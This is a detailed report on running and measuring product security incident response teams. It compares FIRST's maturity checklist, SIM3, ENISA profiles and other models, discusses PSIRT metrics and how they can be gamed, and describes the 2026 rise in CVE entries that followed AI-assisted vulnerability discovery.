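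Much of this is Harris's own account, and the MSRC's reasoning had some basis, because many bug bars give less weight to attacks that need prior access. But the case shows why a company needs a way to appeal the PSIRT's decisions. An employee who threatens to publish, as an outside finder can, may lose their job. Someone outside the PSIRT, such as a senior engineer from another division, could review rejected reports when the finder objects.

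### What one part-time person can do

Many companies can't afford even two full-time people. FIRST says a PSIRT should have some dedicated staff, but recognises that companies often start by assigning the work as a secondary duty. At a minimum, the person assigned should record each report, pass it to someone who understands the product and follow it until the company has fixed the flaw, reduced the risk or formally accepted it. The company also needs a published email address, a scoring system and a way to tell customers about fixes.

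Suppose a firm of 12 people makes controllers for garden sprinklers, and a developer spends one day a week on security reports. The owner signs a one-page mandate. The developer sets up a shared mailbox and lists who knows which part of the product. FIRST allows new teams to start with reports from researchers and employees and to add customers' reports later, but this firm can easily include customers' reports from the start by asking its only support employee to forward anything that looks like a vulnerability.

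The team should also publish a page that tells finders where to write, what to include and when to expect an answer. Biro and colleagues found that PSIRTs rarely published how quickly they would acknowledge a report or how much detail they wanted. The researchers recommend adapting a standard template that CSIRTs use to describe themselves.

A second person has to read the mailbox when the developer is away. If the firm sells its controllers in the EU, someone who handles reports only on Tuesdays will probably miss the 24-hour deadline for sending an early warning about an attack.

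The developer may also have written the faulty code. It is hard to be objective about one's own mistakes, so the owner should review every report the developer wants to reject. For a difficult case, the firm could pay an outside tester for a day.

An outside reporting platform such as HackerOne can take over some of the administration. Only one PSIRT in the survey by Biro and colleagues used such a platform for its disclosure programme. It liked the easy setup and the publicity, and didn't have to run the service itself. The PSIRTs they interviewed preferred to keep vulnerability details on their own systems, and said they handled too few vulnerabilities each year to need a platform. The sprinkler firm probably receives even fewer, so a mailbox should be enough until the developer starts to fall behind.

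One day a week leaves no time to search for unreported flaws or train ten groups of people, and it won't be enough in an emergency. The firm should decide in advance which work the developer can drop if attackers start using a flaw, and which security company it will call for help.

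## What do the maturity models measure?

A maturity model describes the stages a team can go through and gives criteria for each. A company can use one to decide what its PSIRT should do next, or to show customers and partners the team's progress. Some models count the services a team offers, while others rate how well, or at least how reliably, the team performs them, so the same team can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

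### FIRST's three levels

FIRST's 2019 maturity document describes basic, intermediate and advanced PSIRTs. A basic team (Level 1) can receive a report, decide whether it describes a vulnerability, get the flaw fixed and announce the fix. An intermediate team (Level 2) also has a charter, knows which colleagues it needs, can reproduce flaws and keeps baseline figures on its own work. An advanced team (Level 3) works more with people outside the PSIRT. It gets to know finders, watches for flaws in components, coordinates with other vendors and trains developers.

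Annex 7 of the document is a checklist of 46 tasks. The table gives them in shortened form.

| Area | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Executive sponsorship; list of stakeholders; budget; policies | Charter; organisational model; support from managers and stakeholders; staffing needs; further tools; rules on supported versions; baseline metrics; register of products and their dependencies | Fuller policies; cost of handling vulnerabilities |
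| Stakeholders | None | Key internal stakeholders; downstream stakeholders; communications during incidents | Contact with finders; membership of bodies such as FIRST; stakeholder metrics |
| Discovery | Intake of reports; email address with an encryption key | Process for finding unreported vulnerabilities | Monitoring of components; monitoring of outside sources for new vulnerabilities; metrics |
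| Triage | Intake process; workflows for qualification and analysis | List of finders who send good reports; ability to reproduce flaws | None |
| Remediation | Analysis of the options; record of the fix | Formal plan for managing remedies | Advanced incident handling; release metrics |
| Disclosure | CVE and CVSS; templates; notices to stakeholders; credit for finders | Notification system; metrics | Playbook for coordination with the industry |
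| Training | None | Training for the PSIRT; ways to give feedback | Training for developers; continuing education for all stakeholders |
| Number of tasks | 14 | 19 | 13 |

FIRST's descriptions of the levels include expectations about experience and quality, most of which the checklist does not cover. An advanced team, for example, should have handled several large vulnerabilities, and its colleagues should no longer find the process new or surprising. It should also review figures such as customer satisfaction and patch delivery with its stakeholders. FIRST tells new teams to provide the Level 1 services consistently before they take on more.

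The descriptions and the checklist also differ on the order of the work. FIRST stresses a clear charter in its description of Level 1, but the checklist doesn't include one until Level 2. The description of Level 2 mentions synchronising updates with other organisations, but the checklist doesn't include the playbook for this until Level 3. A new team that reads only the checklist may therefore write its charter later than FIRST intended.

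### The picture company on the checklist

Suppose the company that makes the web gallery, the desktop editor and the picture frame fills in the checklist two months after the frame's last update. A full-time case manager heads its PSIRT, and a colleague from the support desk stands in during absences. Engineers, a lawyer and a press officer help when asked. Since the attacks, the company has added the frame to its bills of materials, subscribed to its suppliers' advisories and taught its developers to test image libraries with malformed pictures.

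| Level | Tasks done | Tasks missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 of 14 | None |
| 2 | 16 of 19 | Charter; process for finding unreported vulnerabilities; training for the PSIRT |
| 3 | 4 of 13 | Fuller policies; cost of handling vulnerabilities; contact with finders; membership of outside bodies; stakeholder metrics; monitoring of outside sources; discovery metrics; release metrics; continuing education |

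The company has done 34 of the 46 tasks, but it can't tell from the document which level it has reached, because FIRST gives no rule for converting completed tasks into a level. On a strict reading, the three missing tasks keep the company at Level 1. But FIRST also writes that Level 2 teams "typically" have certain capabilities, so a more generous reader could place the company at Level 2. Neither level describes the company well, because the attacks on the frames have already led it to do four Level 3 tasks: monitoring components, handling serious incidents, coordinating with the industry and training developers.

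Nobody outside the company checks its answers either. The company ticked the box for executive sponsorship because its chief security officer has always supported the PSIRT, though only in conversation. FIRST calls a written mandate critical in its description of Level 1, but the checklist item reads only "Secure executive sponsorship". An outside assessor might have asked to see a written mandate.

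### What the ticks leave out

FIRST uses "maturity" in the document to mean a profile of a team and the capabilities it provides. Its levels don't cover capacity, which is the number of vulnerabilities and incidents a team can manage at once. They also don't cover how well a team governs, documents, performs and measures its work, and FIRST refers readers to another model, SIM3, for that.

FIRST defines maturity differently in its framework for CSIRTs, as a "level of proficiency" in carrying out functions or services. *De-Facto Standards for CSIRTs and other security teams*, by the European response-team association TF-CSIRT, reproduces this definition. The PSIRT checklist measures the range of a team's services, so it gives little information about maturity in this sense.

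The picture company ticked the box for documenting the fix, although its first fix for the gallery left a way to crash the library. It would have ticked the same box if the fix had worked. The company handles five reports a month. If finders with AI tools began to send it 50, the case manager would soon fall weeks behind, but the company could still correctly tick all the same boxes.

Other models have the same limitation. The Software Engineering Institute, the American research centre that includes CERT/CC, has a maturity model for incident management that measures whether a team performs an activity but not how well, according to a textbook from the CAUL OER Collective. Such a model is quicker to fill in, and two people are more likely to agree on whether a team has a tracking system than on whether it uses the system well.

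FIRST's placement of component monitoring at Level 3 is harder to defend. FIRST puts the register of products and dependencies at Level 2, but a team that has the register and doesn't watch for announcements may learn of a public flaw in a component after attackers do. Even the sprinkler firm's developer, who has one day a week for security, could start monitoring within an hour by subscribing to the main suppliers' mailing lists. The firm would need far longer to set up some of the Level 2 tasks, such as a training programme.

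The checklist makes more sense as a guide for new teams, and most of the document reads like one. FIRST addresses someone who has just been told to set up a PSIRT, and advises teams to choose the initiatives that benefit their business most. That reader needs to know what to do first and has little use for a score. A strict scoring rule could even lead the picture company to spend a month on stakeholder metrics to reach Level 3 when it would do better to look for unreported flaws. The checklist works well as a plan for a team's first few years because the company can see at once that it has no charter and that nobody is looking for flaws before finders do.

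However, the levels are a poor way "to demonstrate Operational Capability and Maturity", which is the purpose given in the heading above them. A customer choosing between two galleries would learn little from hearing that one vendor is at Level 3, because the vendor chose both the rule and the result. FIRST's PSIRT group may have noticed this problem, which would explain why it planned a separate maturity assessment in 2022.

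### How SIM3 works

CSIRTs have used SIM3, the Security Incident Management Maturity Model, since 2008. Don Stikvoort wrote the original version with the support of other specialists, and the Open CSIRT Foundation now maintains it. *SIM3 v2 interim* (Stikvoort, Kossakowski and Maj, 2023) lists 45 parameters, which are the aspects of a team that an assessor rates, and divides them into four groups called quadrants.

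| Quadrant | Parameters | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 11 | Mandate; authority; description of services; speed of response |
| Human | 7 | Code of conduct; cover for absent staff; technical training; contact with other teams |
| Tools | 10 | List of information sources; tracking system; reliable phones and messaging |
| Processes | 17 | Escalation to senior managers; handling of confidential information; audit and feedback |

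An assessor rates every parameter on the same scale from 0 to 4. The examples below concern one parameter, the process for telling senior managers about a serious incident.

| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team has nothing, or has never thought about it | The assessor's question produces blank looks |
| 1 | People know what to do, but nobody has written it down | Everyone says they would phone the chief security officer |
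| 2 | Someone has written it down, without formal approval | A page on the team's internal website gives the number to call |
| 3 | The head of the team, or someone higher, has formally approved it | The head of the PSIRT has signed off the page |
| 4 | Someone above the head of the team also checks it regularly and gives feedback | The audit department reviews the procedure every year and tells the team what to improve |

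A rating of 1 is common among new teams, but Stikvoort and colleagues also find it in experienced ones, where a few experts know how to do a job and have never written it down. They suggest asking several team members to explain the same procedure. The answers will probably differ enough to convince the team that it needs a written version.

The step from 2 to 3 depends only on approval. A whole team may have used a drop-down list of incident types in its case database for years, but it still gets only a 2 for classifying incidents until its head formally approves the list. For a 4, good practice is a check from above at least every two years, and usually every year. The check has to lead to feedback, so a report that goes only to the executives is not enough.

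SIM3 therefore mostly measures whether a team has written down its way of working, whether someone with authority has approved it, and whether anyone checks it. This is some evidence of reliability, because a written procedure remains when an expert leaves and makes finders with similar reports more likely to get similar treatment. Regular audits also give the team a chance to tell executives that it needs more staff.

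However, a written and approved procedure can still be a bad one. A PSIRT could adopt a rule that engineers test each fix only with the finder's own example, have the audit department check every year that engineers follow it, and still get a 4. Stikvoort and colleagues warn of a related danger, that too many separate documents can become a "separate paper reality" that has little to do with the team's daily work. They recommend building the procedures into the systems people use.

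A few parameters have minimum requirements beyond documentation. A team needs at least three members, who can be part-time. When another response team it works with contacts it, a person must reply within two working days. The team also needs another way to make calls if its phones fail, and it must be able to use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how widely recipients may share information.

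SIM3 has almost no requirements about which services a team offers. One parameter, the service description, covers whether the team has defined its services. Stikvoort and colleagues leave the choice of services to the team, but recommend choosing from FIRST's framework for CSIRTs. A company can therefore use a services framework to decide what its team should do, and SIM3 to assess how firmly the team has established those services.

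### ENISA's profiles and outside audits

SIM3's 45 ratings don't add up to a level by themselves, so organisations that use it publish profiles, which list the minimum ratings a certain kind of team should have. *ENISA CSIRT Maturity Framework* (Dufkova, Stikvoort and colleagues, 2022) sets out three steps for national CSIRTs, called Basic, Intermediate and Advanced. Six of the 45 parameters show how the minimum ratings rise.

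| Parameter | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Escalation to senior managers | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Cover for absent staff | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Process for resolving incidents | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Tracking system | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Technical training | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each step sets a minimum rating for each of the 45 parameters, and a team has to meet all of them to reach the step. Basic requires at least a 3 on 11 parameters and at least a 1 or 2 on the other 34. A team that misses any of these is "Under-basic". Advanced requires at least a 4 on 22 parameters and at least a 3 on the other 23. Anyone can work out a team's step from its 45 ratings, which isn't possible with ticks on FIRST's checklist.

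The minimums reflect the job of a national CSIRT. Such a team acts for a whole country, so Dufkova and colleagues expect a government or a law to give it its mandate, and they ask for high organisational ratings even at the Basic step. According to the document's text, no parameter in the human quadrant needs more than a 3, but its list of minimums requires a 4 for staff cover and staff development at the Advanced step. A team preparing for an assessment should probably follow the list.

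ENISA's method starts with a self-assessment. An experienced member of another national team then reviews the ratings, preferably in person. This gives the team some outside criticism without the cost of a formal audit, although two teams that work together every week may be reluctant to lower each other's ratings.

TF-CSIRT goes further and certifies teams. Its auditors take up to 12 months to rate a team, including a one-day on-site workshop, according to TF-CSIRT's *Invitation for Certification*. Certified teams must repeat the process every three years, according to Trusted Introducer's *SIM3 Reference Model*, which describes an earlier version of SIM3.

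SIM3 has spread well beyond Europe. TF-CSIRT reports that a Japanese association uses it for more than 500 teams. CSIRTAmericas' *CSIRTs Americas Baseline* (2025) sets minimum ratings for CSIRTs in the member states of the Organization of American States.

### Is there a version for PSIRTs?

None of these is a full SIM3 profile for PSIRTs. In their interim version, Stikvoort and colleagues announced additions for other types of team in 2024. TF-CSIRT still lists the interim version as current and expects the full version 2 in 2026.

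Many SIM3 parameters suit a PSIRT unchanged, because any team needs a mandate, trained staff and a tracking system. Others would need changes. For example, one parameter in the tools quadrant is a list of the hardware and software that the team's clients use. A PSIRT can't know everything its customers have, so its equivalent would be a bill of materials for each product. SIM3 also has no separate parameters for reproducing a flaw, testing a remedy or planning a release, which make up much of a PSIRT's work.

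FIRST's membership rules contain the nearest thing to a PSIRT profile. FIRST (2023) requires a team applying for full membership to assess itself with SIM3 and reach minimum ratings on 11 parameters. FIRST has reworded these parameters for PSIRTs but kept the same minimums as for CSIRTs, which also match the minimums for those parameters at ENISA's Basic step.

Each applicant needs two existing members as sponsors. One sponsor visits the team, in person or by video, and verifies the 11 ratings. The sponsor can also discuss the remaining parameters. FIRST asks for flexibility when the applicant is a PSIRT. FIRST has checked applicants this way since November 2021, so a PSIRT that joined earlier may never have gone through this process.

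The application form also lists all 28 services in the PSIRT framework, and applicants mark the ones they offer. FIRST therefore collects information on both the range of services and how the team is run, but it doesn't ask which of the three levels in its own maturity document the team has reached.

### The picture company on SIM3

Joining a body such as FIRST is one of the Level 3 tasks that the picture company hasn't done. To see whether it could join, the case manager rates the PSIRT on the 11 parameters.

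| Parameter | Minimum | Company | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 3 | 1 | The chief security officer has only given it in conversation |
| Constituency (whom the team serves) | 3 | 2 | A page on the internal website lists the groups; nobody has approved it |
| Authority | 3 | 1 | Engineers usually help when asked; nothing in writing says they must |
| Responsibility | 3 | 1 | Everyone has a rough idea of it |
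| Service description | 3 | 3 | An approved public page gives the contact details, hours, services and disclosure policy |
| Organisational framework | 3 | 0 | The team has no charter |
| Code of conduct | 2 | 0 | The company has only a general code for all employees |
| Staff cover | 2 | 1 | The team has two members, one fewer than the minimum |
| Contact with other teams | 2 | 1 | The case manager would like to go to meetings, but there is no plan |
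| Escalation to senior managers | 3 | 2 | The team wrote a page after the attacks; nobody has approved it |
| Handling of confidential information | 2 | 2 | A page explains how to store exploits and label shared information |

The company meets two of the 11 minimums, so a sponsor could not yet recommend it. It scores zero for the code of conduct because Stikvoort and colleagues don't accept a general company code. PSIRT staff have working exploits for the company's products, and a general code is unlikely to cover what they may do with them.

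The two models' results differ most clearly on emergencies. On FIRST's checklist, the company ticked advanced incident handling, a Level 3 task, because it had opened a situation room and released the editor update the next day. On SIM3, it gets only a 2 for escalation because its written procedure is an unapproved page. Both results are fair, because the people who handled the attacks did it well and remember how, but the next emergency may come after the case manager has left.

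The results also differ on executive support. The company gets a tick for sponsorship but scores 1 for its mandate in SIM3. The SIM3 score is the more useful warning here, because nobody has put that support in writing.

The company could improve its ratings in perhaps a month without making its products any safer. The chief security officer could sign a mandate and a charter. The case manager could adopt FIRST's code of ethics, name an engineer as the team's third, part-time member and write a plan for meeting other teams. Because the case manager heads the team, their signature on the escalation page would be enough to raise its rating from 2 to 3. Looking for unreported flaws would probably do more for customers, but it would raise none of the 11 ratings.

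A company in this position should do some of both. The mandate and a third person who can answer reports are worth having for their own sake. The company can leave the rest of the paperwork until it has someone looking for flaws in its image code.

### The Vulnerability Coordination Maturity Model

SIM3 began with teams that protect networks, while the Vulnerability Coordination Maturity Model deals directly with what happens when an outside researcher reports a flaw. Katie Moussouris created it as chief policy officer of HackerOne, the reporting platform, which released it for free in 2015. Luta Security, the company she went on to found, published a later edition, *Vulnerability Coordination Maturity Model* (2020), which has three levels in each of five areas.

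| Area | Basic | Advanced | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | Executives support answering reports and are committed to security | Policy and process follow the ISO standards or something comparable | The work has executive support, processes, a budget and dedicated staff |
| Engineering | Clear way to receive reports; internal bug database | Separate tracking of security bugs; record of decisions, delays and trade-offs | Engineers use trends and root causes to eliminate whole classes of flaw |
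| Communications | Verifiable channel for advisories | Repeatable messages for finders, partners, customers and the media | Structured sharing of information, such as early notice to partners |
| Analytics | Number and severity of flaws over time | Root causes lead to changes in development | Live data on attacks can change the plan for a fix |
| Incentives | Thanks or gifts; public promise of no legal action | Bounties, or rewards that only this company can offer | Incentives designed to disrupt the market for vulnerabilities |

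The higher levels depend less on having a service than on using its results. Counting flaws is Basic, while using lessons from them to change how developers work is Advanced. The model therefore covers some of the quality that FIRST's checklist leaves out. It doesn't combine the five areas into one level, so a good result in one can't hide a bad result in another.

The picture company reaches Advanced in engineering because it tracks security bugs separately and recorded its decision to delay the frame's fix. It also reaches Advanced in analytics because its review of the attacks led to new tests for image libraries. It is Basic in communications because it has a public advisory page but improvises its messages to partners and journalists. It is also Basic in the organisational area because its process doesn't follow any standard, although it has a budget and one dedicated employee, as an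 Expert team should.

The company doesn't even reach Basic in incentives, because it thanked the researcher by name but has never promised not to sue finders. FIRST's checklist has no task for such a promise at any level, and none of SIM3's 45 parameters requires one. The company had ticked every Level 1 task without noticing the omission, though a finder worried about being sued would see it immediately. The company could fix it by adding a paragraph to its website.

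The criteria are only a sentence or two long, which leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. "Executive support", for instance, could mean a signed mandate or a friendly conversation. A company can buy an outside assessment based on the model from Luta Security, but that firm also sells help with any weaknesses it finds. Almost no company can reach the Expert level for incentives. The picture company, for example, has no realistic way to disrupt the market for vulnerabilities and no reason to try.

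Luta Security recommends using the model before launching a bug bounty, and warns that bounties don't replace other security testing. A company that pays for reports before it can triage them will get more than it can handle, and finders will have to wait for both a reply and payment.

### SAMM and BSIMM

Two broader models cover all of a company's software security. Lavery (2016), in *RSA*, explains that the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) helps a company decide which areas of application security to invest in. Lavery contrasts it with Moussouris's model, which deals with the narrower case of outside researchers reporting flaws. BSIMM is therefore more useful to someone planning a company's whole security programme than to someone running only the PSIRT.

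The Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM) comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, and one part of it covers incidents. OWASP's *Incident Management* defines an incident as something that violates an asset's security goals or is about to. The attacks on the picture frames clearly meet this definition, but the researcher's original report probably doesn't, because nobody was attacking the products yet. A PSIRT spends most of its time on reports of that kind, so this part of SAMM covers only the emergencies in its work.

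SAMM, however, grades answers better than FIRST's checklist, on which a company either has a process or doesn't. SAMM's questions on incident response have four possible answers: no; yes, for some incidents; yes, for at least half; and yes, for most or all. To answer yes at all, a company must also meet quality criteria, such as having a defined person or role for handling incidents and documenting them. A company that handled four incidents last year and documented only one could answer at most "yes, for some incidents".

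A PSIRT could apply the same scale to its ordinary reports. It could measure how often it replied to the finder on time, how often it found every affected product, and how often it released a fix that needed no later correction. On the last measure, the picture company would have to count the gallery's first fix as a failure. FIRST's Level 3 tasks include release metrics, but a team can meet that requirement by having some metrics, regardless of the results.

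## Do the measurements show that such teams work?

A PSIRT's metrics can show whether the team meets its own deadlines, but they show little about whether customers are safer. The framework's Service 1.7 covers reporting metrics to stakeholders, and Services 2.5, 4.4 and 5.4 cover metrics on discovery, remediation and disclosure.

### What FIRST tells teams to count

In Service 1.7, FIRST advises the PSIRT to ask each group what it wants to know before collecting any data. Some people care most about how quickly patches come out, and others about what the team costs. The PSIRT then agrees with each group on a format and a schedule, and keeps all the figures in one place to see trends. It should also explain the figures, because "data without context is meaningless".

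Services 2.5 and 4.4 each have two kinds of metrics reports. Operational reports mostly cover the number and types of flaws, and business reports mostly cover whether people did their work on time. Service 5.4 has only operational reports, which cover what the team publishes. The table shows the main metrics from all three.

| Metric | What the team counts | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Reported and confirmed flaws | Reports received, and how many were right | Workload |
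| On-time response rate | Share of reports with a first reply within the company's deadline | Whether finders get prompt answers |
| Time to triage | Time from receiving a report to finishing triage | Performance or workload of PSIRT staff |
| On-time impact assessment and fix plan | Share that product teams finish within the deadline | Performance of product teams |
| On-time remediation rate | Share of fixes delivered within the deadline, counted from the report | Performance of the whole company |
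| Unwelcome surprises | Flaws that someone published without coordination, that attackers used, or that the vendor learned of from the media | Risk to products |
| Advisories, CVE entries and page views | Number of each | How much the team publishes, and how many people read it |

Teams can also sort confirmed flaws by component and by type of mistake. A company may want to replace a library that accounts for half of its flaws. If most of the flaws are the same programming mistake, the company can teach developers to avoid making it. FIRST also suggests counting reports by source to see how well known the PSIRT is.

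FIRST sets no target for any of these metrics, and each company measures its on-time rates against its own deadlines. A vendor that allows 120 days for a fix and meets that deadline 90% of the time may well be slower than one that allows 30 days and meets it 60% of the time, so customers comparing vendors need to see the deadlines too.

The four services have no metric for whether customers install a fix. Page views come closest, and FIRST suggests that a team whose advisories get few readers could start contacting customers directly.

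CSIRTs have more guidance than PSIRTs. The metrics that FIRST completed for the CSIRT framework in July 2026 come with advice on putting them into practice. FIRST announced no PSIRT counterpart between then and mid-November.

### One month at a doorbell company

Suppose a company that makes video doorbells receives 40 reports in March. Its PSIRT acknowledges 34 of them within the company's limit of two working days and eventually confirms 12. Engineers fix nine of the 12 within the deadline.

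- On-time response rate: 34 ÷ 40 = 85%
- Confirmed share: 12 ÷ 40 = 30%
- On-time remediation rate: 9 ÷ 12 = 75%

The head of the PSIRT can use these figures to look into the exceptions. The six late replies all went to people who wrote over a holiday weekend, so the team needs a weekend rota. The three late fixes were all for an old model whose developers had moved to another project, so the PSIRT asks for a permanent contact there.

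The company learned of one of the 12 flaws from an attack, when a customer saw a stranger's messages on the doorbell's screen. This flaw appears in the monthly figures only as a 1 under unwelcome surprises, but it deserves more of the executives' attention than all three percentages.

### What happens when reports double

In April the company receives 80 reports, but the number of real flaws is still 12. The share of reports confirmed as real falls to 15%, although the products are no worse and the PSIRT is as competent as before.

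The PSIRT has enough people to triage 50 reports a month, so 30 are left over at the end of April. If the real flaws are spread evenly among the reports, the team confirms seven or eight in April and the rest wait. The table shows what happens if reports keep arriving at the same rate and the team takes them in order.

| Months since reports doubled | Reports waiting | Real flaws among them | Wait for a new report |
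|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4 or 5 | 18 days |
| 3 | 90 | 13 or 14 | 54 days |
| 5 | 150 | 22 or 23 | 90 days |

After five months, a finder with a 90-day deadline could publish a flaw before anyone at the company has tested it. Under the 30-day deadline Google's Project Zero plans for 2028, this would happen before the end of the second month.

An automatic reply can raise the on-time response rate to 100% even while the queue grows. The doorbell company should therefore also track how many reports are waiting and how old the oldest one is, neither of which is on FIRST's list.

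The company could hire more people, or use a short first check to reject some of the invalid reports. FIRST suggests checking reports before opening cases when many reports arrive. Checking every report would prevent the backlog if the check took little time and removed 30 of the 68 invalid reports each month. But the less time someone spends on a report, the more likely they are to reject a real flaw, especially one that the finder described badly.

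### Better figures without safer customers

The company could improve most of its figures without making its doorbells safer. For example, if the PSIRT had rejected the three flaws that engineers fixed late, the on-time remediation rate for March would have been nine out of nine. The team could also rate a Critical flaw as High to get a longer deadline. At the picture company in the earlier example, this would add 31 days.

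Time to triage is just as easy to improve. A team with a long queue can triage the newest reports first, each within two days. Its average will look excellent because it leaves out the old reports still waiting.

A product manager whose bonus depends on the on-time rate has a reason to argue for a lower severity, and may sincerely believe the argument. FIRST expects teams to adjust their bug bars often, partly because of the volume of incoming reports. A team with too many reports may have good reason to stop treating trivial bugs as vulnerabilities, but a stricter bar leaves fewer flaws to fix by the deadline whether or not the excluded bugs were harmless.

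FIRST's on-time remediation rate measures time from the report. If it measured time from confirmation, a company could leave a report unconfirmed for two months and still count the fix as fast. To catch other ways of making the results look better, a company could have someone outside the PSIRT review a sample of rejected reports and lowered scores each quarter. It could also count fixes that needed a later correction, which otherwise count as successes.

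Some figures get worse when a team improves. A PSIRT that publishes its address more widely will receive more reports, which is what FIRST wants, and one that starts looking for attacks will find more of them.

Even an accurate time to fix doesn't show how many customers' devices have received the fix. Suppose two companies have each sold 10,000 doorbells with the same flaw. The first releases a fix after 20 days, but owners have to install it themselves, and only 30% have done so by day 60. The second takes 40 days, but its doorbells update themselves, and 95% have the fix by day 60. The first company has the shorter time to fix, but 7,000 of its doorbells are still vulnerable at that point, compared with 500 of the second company's.

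### The flood of vulnerabilities in 2026

Many teams had to deal with far more vulnerabilities in 2026 than they had planned for. In February, FIRST (2026) used past publication data to forecast a median of 59,427 new CVE entries for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. The forecast allowed for the total to exceed the median by more than it might fall short. In June, FIRST raised the forecast to about 66,000.

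APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) put the volume at more than 46% above the original forecast, but the higher forecast of 66,000 is only 11% above the original 59,427. The data in Jerry Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) explain the difference. Gamblin, a co-author of FIRST's forecast, compared the 20,293 entries from January to April with a monthly forecast that added up to only 43,757 for the year.

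The June forecast also soon proved too low. Gamblin's revised model had projected 5,499 entries for August, but SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026) recorded 10,536. The total passed 66,000 in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*. On 13 November the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *100.000 CVEs*. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. If the autumn's pace continues, the year's total will probably exceed the upper limit of FIRST's February interval.

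Much of the growth in CVE entries in the first four months of the year came from better cataloguing, so more entries don't necessarily mean more flaws in software. GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open-source projects, published 4,313 entries in that period, up from 785 a year earlier. According to Gamblin, some of these were for flaws GitHub had already listed in its own database. VulnCheck went from 26 entries to 837 by numbering flaws that no other organisation had claimed.

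By autumn AI had become the more important cause. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the year's entries to people using AI to search for flaws. Few came from the best-known effort, Anthropic's Project Glasswing. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 entries by 9 November, about 0.5% of the total, so most must have come from many other researchers and companies.

Attackers use only a small share of these flaws, about 1.4% according to VulnCheck. VulnCheck describes the share as stable, so the number used still rises when the total doubles. In *There's only so much code*, written for Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, Dontje (2026) reports slower growth, with known exploited vulnerabilities up 37% in a year and CVE entries up 105%. This fits FIRST's statement in June that vulnerabilities posing an immediate risk had not increased as fast as the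 total. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig's *Google* (2026). VulnCheck, Talos and Google use different lists, but all three found more exploited flaws than before.

Customers also have less time to react. VulnCheck found that the median time from a vulnerability's CVE entry to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. A customer who installs a fix 100 days after the CVE entry, which would usually have been soon enough in 2025, would now usually be too late.

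### The limits of capacity

Éireann Leverett, who leads FIRST's forecasting team, said in June that the main challenge for defenders was now "the capacity to verify, coordinate, and prioritize" vulnerabilities rather than finding them (quoted in Salivio, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, 2026).

FIRST advises teams to concentrate on flaws that attackers use or are likely to use. It said that teams doing this should not have to hire staff in proportion to the number of CVE entries. Gamblin's figures support this for customers. Gamblin expected fewer than 1% of the entries from GitHub and VulnCheck between May and December to be on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities or to have a predicted chance of exploitation above 10%.

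The advice is less helpful to a PSIRT. A hospital can postpone an update for a flaw that nobody is attacking, but the vendor has to test a report before it knows whether there is a flaw, and a private report has no CVE entry or exploitation forecast. Verification therefore takes up the PSIRT's time even when the flaw turns out to be minor.

A PSIRT can still make it easier for customers to set priorities. In June 2026 CISA told US federal agencies to set their deadlines for fixes by asking four questions:

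1. Can people reach the system from the internet?
2. Are attackers already using the flaw?
3. Can they automate the whole attack?
4. Would they gain partial or full control?

In the worst case, an agency has three days to install the fix and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Only the agency can answer the first question, but the vendor can usually answer the last two in its advisory. The share of advisories that include those answers would be a better metric than the number of advisories.

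### How AI has changed what arrives

AI tools have produced large numbers of valid findings. According to Gamblin, Anthropic's models found 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in version 148 of its Firefox browser, and a newer model found 271 old bugs that Mozilla fixed in version 150. Mozilla published 176 CVE entries between January and April, up from 73 a year earlier. In such cases, a high share of the findings can be confirmed and still leave engineers with a great deal of work, because they have to fix everything they confirm.

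Microsoft's monthly releases show how large this work can get. Before June 2026, they averaged about 100 vulnerability advisories. The September release had 975 and the October release 1,415. Dontje attributes the increase to AI models searching decades of old code, and expects the numbers to fall once vendors have cleared the backlog and check new code with the same tools. That is plausible for old code, but AI may also help people write new code faster than anyone checks it.

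Dontje reports that larger vendors can handle the pressure for now. Microsoft's releases support this, since a company that publishes over ten times as many advisories must have found a way to process them. The releases don't show that customers can keep up. In *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* (2026), James Wilson argues that the number of bugs fixed in an update is misleading because some are much easier to exploit than others. Only three of the 975 flaws in the September release were under attack when Dontje wrote in October, so a customer who knew which three could install those fixes first.

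Some of the extra work falls on other companies. Microsoft tells Talos in advance about the flaws attackers are most likely to use, so that Talos can prepare ways to detect attacks. Talos has had to put more people and money into finishing this work on time. A PSIRT that releases ten times as many fixes should therefore warn its partners as well as its customers.

Open-source projects have fewer people to handle reports. Curl's rule that people should report low- and medium-severity flaws in public took effect on 26 October 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, attributed the rule to a surge in reports, many from researchers using AI tools. More than 90% of the reports in recent years had been below high severity.

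If the doorbell company had the same mix and adopted the same rule, only about eight of its 80 monthly reports would need private handling. The other 72 would still need an answer, but outsiders could help check and fix them. The rule suits curl, whose code is public and whose users include many programmers. But doorbell owners can't help fix closed software, and a public report would tell burglars about the flaw before there was an update.

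PHP's security team has had to deal with more unproductive reports. From July to mid-October, it received more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or unreproducible, while there were 15 CVE entries. If each entry came from one report, fewer than 13% of all these reports led to an entry, slightly below the doorbell company's 15%.

Some of the duplicates in PHP's figure are valid reports. Calif and OpenAI, for example, were both right about the memory problem they reported on the same day. A team that counts the second report as unconfirmed will underestimate the quality of its finders. It may also overlook a warning, because an attacker is more likely to find a flaw that two finders have discovered within days of each other. As more people use similar AI tools on the same code, teams should count duplicates separately from false reports and fix duplicated flaws sooner.

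### What it would take to show that PSIRTs work

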